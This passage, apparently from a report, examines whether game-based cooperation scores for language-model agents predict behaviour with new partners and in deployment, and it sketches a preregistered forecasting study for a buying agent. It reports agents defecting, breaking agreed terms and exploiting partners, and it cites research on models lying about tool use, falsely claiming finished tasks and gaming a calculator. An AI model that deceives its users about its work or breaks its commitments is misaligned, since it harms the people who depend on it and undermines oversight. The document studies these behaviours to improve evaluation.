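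score = (agent's reward − worst agent's reward) / (best agent's reward − worst agent's reward)

The worst agent is often one that moves at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario. The score therefore depends on which agents are in the comparison. If the random agent earns 20, the tested agent 60 and the best agent 100, the score is 0.5. If researchers later add an agent that earns 180, the score drops to 0.25, even though the tested agent's play hasn't changed.

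Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents with each of three algorithms. The prosocial agents shared their rewards during training. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish ones. With unfamiliar partners, these prosocial agents scored closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them. Comparing the two versions' training scores would not have revealed this weakness.

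Prosocial training was sometimes an advantage. In a game where players have to clean a river so that berries can grow, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Background players also earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. The best agent for its owner may therefore not be the best for everyone else, and the main Melting Pot score measures only the benefit to the owner.

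The researchers created the background players by rewarding particular behaviors, such as cleaning the river only when others do, rather than sampling them from a real population. The tests can reveal that an agent depends on familiar partners, but not how often it would meet each kind of unfamiliar partner.

### The Concordia contest

Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a similar test for language models at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They competed by writing the surrounding code, which can store memories, make calculations and set the model's prompts.

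The agents played characters in five kinds of story. In one, merchants haggle over fruit. In another, workers decide whether to strike, and each is tempted to keep earning wages while the others strike. A part of the simulation called the game master determined the result of each action and reported it to the agents. For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score in public scenarios. The organizers then tested the final agents in 14 new scenarios, which used the same five kinds of story but varied the time, the place, the number of players and the background characters, some of whom did not cooperate.

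Multiple participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues say the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. We can't tell from these reports whether the ranking changed, because all the agents' scores could have dropped by about the same amount. The organizers also changed the settings and the partners together, so we can't attribute the drop to the partners alone.

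The last stage, in which the best agents played each other, provides clearer evidence. Smith and colleagues compare agents by Elo rating, which they calculate from the agents' results against one another. The table shows the ratings they reproduced for the five finalists and a baseline called the rational agent.

| Agent | New scenarios: Elo (rank of 26) | Playing the other finalists: Elo (rank of 6) |
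|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The agent that ranked first in the new scenarios was last among the finalists. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.14, so the first ranking did not predict the second.

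Some reshuffling was to be expected because the finalists' ratings were so close. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent with a lead of d points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The top five were within 26 points of each other, which gives the first only a 54% chance of beating the fifth. This closeness does less to explain why the leading agent fell from 111 points above the baseline, which implies a 65% chance of beating it, to 26 points below, which implies 46%.

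An agent's rank also depends on the ranking method. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents in the new scenarios by five methods, and the eventual winner placed anywhere from joint second to 13th. The leading agent was first or joint first by four methods and joint second by the other, so a lucky choice of method does not easily explain its fall.

Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and Smith and colleagues say that it sometimes failed to produce relevant output. More capable models might adapt better to new partners, but the contest tested only one model.

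### A new partner every round

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six newer or larger models in every possible pairing. They also compared two versions of the same games. In one, an agent kept the same partners for the whole match. In the other, it got a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent moves. They told every model to maximize its own points.

When partners stayed the same, the models earned an average of 59% of the gain from full cooperation. This fell to 32% when partners changed, and to 23% when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models and payoffs were the same in all three conditions. More information about strangers seems to have made cooperation less likely, although in theory it should help agents distinguish a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.

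The models' order changed as well. The table gives each model's average payoff on the same scale.

| Model | Same partners | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 65% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B | 54% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 34% |

The model that did best with the same partners did worst with changing ones, and the rank correlation between the two conditions is −0.71. With only six models, chance would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about one time in seven, and each percentage has a margin of error of 12 to 18 points. The reversal therefore needs a larger test before it can be treated as established. Changing the partners also changes the agent's incentives, because an agent that never meets the same partner again has less to gain from treating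 the current one well.

Tewolde and colleagues also tried two other arrangements. In the first, players can let a mediator decide for them, and the mediator might cooperate only if everyone else has also delegated. In the second, players can sign a contract that moves points between them. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes every defector transfer 2 points to the other player, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

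The average payoff was 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts, compared with 7% for a single game with neither. A model's cooperation without contracts would therefore be a poor predictor of its cooperation in a marketplace that enforces them, even if its partners stayed the same.

The contract results also show why payoffs are an unreliable measure of cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, which was possible only if its partners got less than their share. Claude averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

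### One different player at the table

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured contributions directly in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. The pool reaches exactly 120 if every player contributes 2 per round. The researchers varied the probability of the catastrophe from 0 to 100%.

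Five models first played with copies of themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 in nearly every round and always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, so it almost never reached the target.

These results with copies don't show whether a model is responding to the situation or following a habit. Four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk, when their money protected nobody, as they did when there was some risk. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk.

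In the next experiment, each model played 200 games with five scripted partners. Some scripts always gave 0, some 2 and some 4, and the rest copied the group's average. In the games where partners gave fixed amounts, the script explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. The level of risk, including any effect that depended on the script, explained at most 5%. For a player making the best possible choices, risk would have explained half. The study's title is a little misleading, because most of the models did adapt to their partners, though rarely in the way that would have earned them the most.

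Of the 1,000 scripted games, the models played only 186 optimally, and in all of those the best strategy was to contribute 20 in total. Some mistakes were understandable, since nobody had told the models that their partners followed scripts, and they may have contributed early on to find out. But Qwen and Grok also contributed 11 or 12 units per game after the target had become impossible to reach, which no belief about their partners could justify.

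Huynh and colleagues then replaced one of six Gemini players with Qwen, and the group's success rate fell from 100% to 37% (11 of 30 games). After nine rounds of equal shares, the pool holds 108 units. If five players contribute 2 in the last round and Qwen contributes nothing, the total is 118, which is 2 short of the target. Withholding that contribution saves Qwen 2 units, but at a 90% risk of catastrophe it lowers Qwen's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

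The weighted average from the previous section would have failed badly here. All-Gemini tables succeeded 100% of the time and all-Qwen tables about 2%, so weighting them five to one would give a forecast of 84%. A weighted average works when an agent deals with one partner at a time and each deal counts separately, but not when everyone's result depends on a shared threshold, because one player can then decide the outcome for all.

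GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less when its partners were more generous. It contributed about 20 units when it played with copies of itself but only 10.5 when it played with five copies of Grok, which contributes far more than its share. An evaluator who used the first result to predict the second would have overestimated Luna's contribution by a factor of nearly two.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, all in one group, Qwen did best, because a player who contributes less than the rest of the group earns more than they do. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Both simulations used the same recorded payoffs, so the winner depended on population size.

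All the mixed games used one prompt, which hinted at equal shares, and each combination of seats and risk had only ten games. The prompt didn't show the current total, so some wasted contributions may be arithmetic errors. Different instructions could change how much harm one Qwen player does, since how often Qwen defected in the last round varied widely between prompts.

### From laboratory populations to markets

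In all these experiments, researchers chose the partners or recruited the people who wrote them. In a market, by contrast, companies adopt new software at different times, often in response to their competitors.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German gasoline stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. This is an example from a real market, but the software did not use language models. In areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. A test of the software at one station whose competitors set prices by hand would have missed the effect. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software, and they were studying its effect on competition rather than validating a test of it.

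None of these studies tested whether a cooperation measure predicts an agent's behavior through such a change. That test would require a forecast based on the agent's test score and records of its behavior before and after its population of partners changed. The Concordia contest comes closest, because the same agents faced two sets of partners in succession. But it compared one test with another, and its agents were never deployed.

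## Designing a prospective study of a cooperation measure

To test a cooperation measure prospectively, researchers need an agent that is about to be released, a forecast of its behavior and a record of what it then does. Suppose a company runs a buying agent for thousands of business customers and is about to replace its language model. An outside evaluator wants to know whether results from a game can predict how often the new agent will break agreed terms. All numbers in this example are invented.

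### Freezing the game

The evaluator chooses a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a reference panel of scripted partners. The score is the share of rounds in which the model defects.

Next, the evaluator freezes everything that could change the score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) says this should include the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on length and retries, and the handling of refusals and unreadable answers. The evaluator should also record when they used a hosted model, because the provider can change the model without renaming it.

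Details such as the choice of model, system prompt and questions can determine the result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen influence their estimates. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other reasonable choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have selected versions to show either that models anchor like people or that they don't anchor at all.

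Any single wording is therefore somewhat arbitrary, even if researchers register it honestly. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions and a rule for combining them, so our evaluator registers five wordings and averages the scores. The evaluator also discloses having tried 15 wordings on older models, since that search could have favored a version that worked by chance.

Vaccaro also argues that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a version that gives the desired result. This is a reply to John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In our example, a researcher could cheaply rerun the game, but not a model's first weeks in the market.

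### Fitting the rule and making the forecast

The company has records for eight earlier models, listed here in order of release.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection in the game | 35% | 55% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| Broken agreements | 17% | 27% | 15% | 14% | 10% | 21% | 12% | 20% |

The best-fitting straight line gives the prediction rule:

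share of broken agreements = 2% + 0.4 × defection rate

The new model defects in 30% of rounds, so the forecast is 14%.

The earlier models typically fell 2.7 percentage points above or below the line. Uncertainty in the line raises the standard error for a new model to 2.9 points. With so few models, an 80% interval extends 1.44 standard errors in each direction, or 4.2 points. The evaluator therefore registers a forecast of 14% with an interval from 10% to 18%. A 95% interval would run from 7% to 21%. That range includes seven of the eight earlier models, so it would give little information about the new one.

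### What the registration contains

The forecast applies to the first new model the company releases to all its customers after March 1. It is void if the company releases no such model by the end of June. The evaluator must test the version the company will release, because further training could change the score.

**Window.** The evaluator counts agreements made on days 8 to 35 after release whose terms all fall due within 14 days, so the last outcomes are known on day 49. Six months would be a natural period for judging a buying agent, but the company might replace the model before then. Because of the shorter window, the forecast doesn't cover long contracts, where the agent might have more to gain from breaking the agreement.

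An agreement counts as broken if the agent fails to carry out a term after the seller has kept its side. An AI grader with fixed instructions applies this definition to 20,000 randomly chosen agreements, and people check 500 of its decisions without seeing the game score. The grader is an open-weight model, so no provider can withdraw it. It has also regraded the records of the eight earlier models.

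In the past, 70% of agreements were with people and 30% with sellers' software. The evaluator will calculate a separate rate for each group and combine the two in these proportions, as for the earlier models. The evaluator will also report the rate for the actual mix of people and software, because that is what customers experience.

The first baseline assumes no change from the previous model, which broke 20% of its agreements, so it predicts 20%. The second uses capability alone, predicting the rate of broken agreements from a line fitted to the eight models' benchmark scores. The two are almost unrelated, so the line predicts roughly the eight models' average rate, 17%.

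The evaluator uses the same logarithmic score as the GPT-5.4 study. The measure fails if the outcome is outside the interval or if either baseline scores better. The result is inconclusive if there are fewer than 5,000 agreements.

Before release, the evaluator can amend anything by filing a new dated version. The last version filed before release remains the main forecast, and any version filed later counts only as outcome-blinded. Once somebody has seen the outcomes, the evaluator can only correct errors and must score every version of the forecast against the corrected figures.

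The evaluator can also register decisions that depend on pilot results. Vaccaro allows this if researchers write the rule in advance, and gives the example of switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Here, the evaluator could register a second set of payoffs to use if the older models in the pilot almost always cooperate or almost always defect.

### The scored result

Seven weeks after release, the grader has classified 10,000 agreements with people and 10,000 with sellers' software. The agent broke 13% of the first group and 23% of the second. At the registered mix, the rate is:

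0.7 × 13% + 0.3 × 23% = 16%

The actual mix was half and half, which gives 18%. The table shows each forecast's extra loss compared with a perfect forecast, in thousandths (lower is better).

| Forecast | Rate | Registered mix (outcome 16%) | Actual mix (outcome 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 14% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Previous model | 20% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Capability alone | 17% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The outcome is inside the interval, and the game's forecast was more accurate than the no-change forecast at the registered mix. But it was less accurate than the forecast from capability alone, so the measure failed under the registered rule. Without the registration, the evaluator could have truthfully reported that the game predicted the rate to within 2 points and halved the error of assuming no change, while leaving out the better baseline. The choice of mix also matters, because the previous model's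 rate at the actual mix would have been more accurate than the game's forecast.

If the agreements are independent, a sample of 20,000 determines the rate to within about half a percentage point, so sampling error probably doesn't explain why the game predicted worse than the capability baseline. But the comparison covers only one new model. The baseline was little more than an average of earlier models, and it could have been close to the new model's rate by luck.

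### Who should hold what

The company and the evaluator both have an interest in the result, so neither should control all the evidence.

| Item | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Game prompts and partner scripts | Evaluator, until the model is final | The company can't train the model on them |
| Unreleased model | Company, with test access for the evaluator | The model stays confidential |
| Forecast and baselines | Public registry, sealed until the window closes | Nobody can alter them, and sellers can't react to them |
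| Sample of agreements and frozen grader | Independent custodian | The company can't select the cases, and the evaluator can't look early |

The company may see the prompts when the evaluator runs them on the company's systems. By then it is too late to train this model on them, but the company could use them to train the next one.

Researchers can also seal a forecast with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a small change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. The evaluator publishes the string before release and the file after the window closes. Anyone can run the function on the file and check that the strings match. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise a seller who knew its format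 could hash all 1,000 rates from 0.0% to 99.9% and find the forecast.

A hash doesn't prove when it was created, so the evaluator has to publish it somewhere with a reliable date. It also doesn't stop the evaluator from sealing forecasts of 10%, 14% and 18% and opening only the most accurate one. A registry can solve both problems if it dates every entry and opens them all on a fixed day.

A forecast that fails may never appear in a journal, even if everyone can check it. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before researchers collect the data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Vaccaro recommends that conferences and journals that publish experiments with AI agents adopt this format. Peer review often takes months, so a company might release the model before the reviewers finish. Researchers could avoid this by submitting one plan for the company's next five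 releases and registering a numerical forecast shortly before each one.

### Predicting a test instead of deployment

In 2024, Chan proposed a faster exercise, which he calls a prediction evaluation. In his main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator for approval. The regulator builds new tests with more varied inputs and describes them in detail to the developer, who works under supervision and can't run them on the model. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results.

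The evaluator could give the company the buying agent's game scores and ask it to predict whether the agent will keep its word in each of 100 simulated purchases. This could be done before the release, but the simulated purchases are also a test, so accurate predictions would not show that the game predicts behavior in use.

Chan regards accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign that the developer doesn't understand how its test results generalize. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. But if the agent keeps its word in 86 of 100 simulated purchases, a developer can reach 86% accuracy by always answering "yes". Chan's other standard, comparison with the control group that knows only basic facts about the model, avoids this problem.

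Chan also considers penalizing developers more heavily for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it. He points out that this would give developers a reason to exaggerate the danger, and suggests also grading their reasoning or penalizing consistent overestimates. It may be simpler to keep the scoring neutral and make the decision rule more cautious. For example, the company could reject any agent whose forecast interval extends above 15%. That rule would have excluded the new agent, whose interval reached 18%.

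Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth running. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them. Grading each developer's predictions would also have little point if almost nobody can predict such results, or if all developers predict them about equally well. His first doubt is persuasive when the extra tests are easy to run and cover the intended use. But no set of tests can cover every seller the agent will meet, and a developer that can't predict the next test result has little basis for predicting how the agent will behave with untested sellers.

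### Working without the company's records

Outsiders can test any released model in games, but they rarely see how it behaves in use. They can still roughly forecast this behavior by replaying old public chats from WildChat. Williams and colleagues found that such forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent private data.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories of misbehavior. Of their forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude. Within a category, the models' ranking on WildChat agreed moderately with their ranking in real use (average rank correlation 0.57). GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at about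 its real rate, although people wrote those chats before the behavior existed.

The method did much worse on six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error they report for all misalignment categories, a factor of 3.6, because these six make up most of that group. The two figures must come from different calculations. Errors for these six were also significantly larger in a separate comparison based on the logarithmic score, so the weakness is probably real even if its size is unclear. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, so they are a poor substitute for a long negotiation that involves payments and deliveries.

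Sheahan and Carroll want companies and researchers to create public collections of agents' work, with users' consent. Outsiders who study a buying agent can also use sellers' own records of their agreements with it. An evaluator could recruit several hundred sellers before the release and ask them to log every agreement with the agent, including those the agent keeps. If the evaluator waited for complaints instead, it would hear mostly from sellers with a grievance. The company would still have to tell the sellers when they were dealing with the agent and which model it used.

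### When the model is replaced before the forecast is scored

Williams and colleagues first looked at GPT-5.4's outcomes on April 21, 2026. Two days later, OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026) puts the gap between the two releases at six weeks, though counting from a GPT-5.4 release on March 5 gives seven. OpenAI published its summary of the results on June 16, almost eight weeks after GPT-5.5's release, which would have been too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt GPT-5.4.

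The researchers could have avoided almost four weeks of this delay by scoring their original forecasts when the outcome window closed on March 26. But despite its short window, the buying-agent study would also produce its result late, on day 49, just as a successor might arrive.

This is a strong objection to using such a study to approve the model it covers. It is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the measure works, because the evaluator can use the results from one release when judging the next. The evaluator can register a forecast for every release and add up the scores. If the game and capability alone were equally likely to give the better forecast each time, the game would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving the better forecast for five releases in a row. At one release every seven weeks, five releases would take about eight months.

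A small advantage would take much longer to establish. If the game's average advantage is half as large as its typical variation from one release to the next, the evaluator would need about 27 releases, or roughly three and a half years, for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the advantage is as large as the variation, eight releases would be enough, which would take a little over a year. Including other companies' agents would speed this up, but the game might work for one company's models and not for another's.

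Running the game again takes few resources, but the evaluator also needs access before every release, a new sample of agreements, and people to check the grader. Keeping the measure unchanged for years may be the hardest part, while its prompts enter training data and the agents take on new work. An evaluator who replaces the game has to start the count again, but running both games for a few releases would show how their scores compare. The outcome measurement also needs to stay unchanged. OpenAI, for example, gave up on a fair validation of its GPT-5.5 forecasts after changing its simulation.

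The prediction rule can change between releases if the evaluator registers the method for updating it, such as recalibration or a complete refit. After the invented result, refitting the rule on all nine models gives 2.7% plus 0.39 times the defection rate. The new rule would forecast 14.3% instead of 14% for another model with the same score. The series then tests the updating method rather than a fixed formula.

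### When older data are enough

A game is worth a prospective study only after it has been tested retrospectively. Comparing game scores with broken agreements for the eight earlier models would take a few days, and the evaluator could drop the game if the two were unrelated.

The same records allow a temporal test. If the evaluator fits a line to the first five models and uses it to predict the last three, the errors are 0.3, 2.5 and 2.8 points. Assuming no change from the previous model gives errors of 11, 9 and 8 points, and predicting the average of the first five gives 4.4, 4.6 and 3.4. These results are a good reason to run a prospective study, but they can't replace one, because the evaluator may have chosen the game after seeing these records. In the prospective test, predictions from the game were less accurate than a forecast close to the average.

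Older data are also better for very rare outcomes. If agents broke one agreement in 10,000, the sample of 20,000 would contain about two cases, while years of records from many models might contain hundreds. A customer choosing between two agents already on the market can also compare their records without forecasting anything.

A prospective study is most useful when a company or regulator plans to use the score to approve new models. Developers then have a reason to train for the test, which could break the relation between the score and behavior found in older models.
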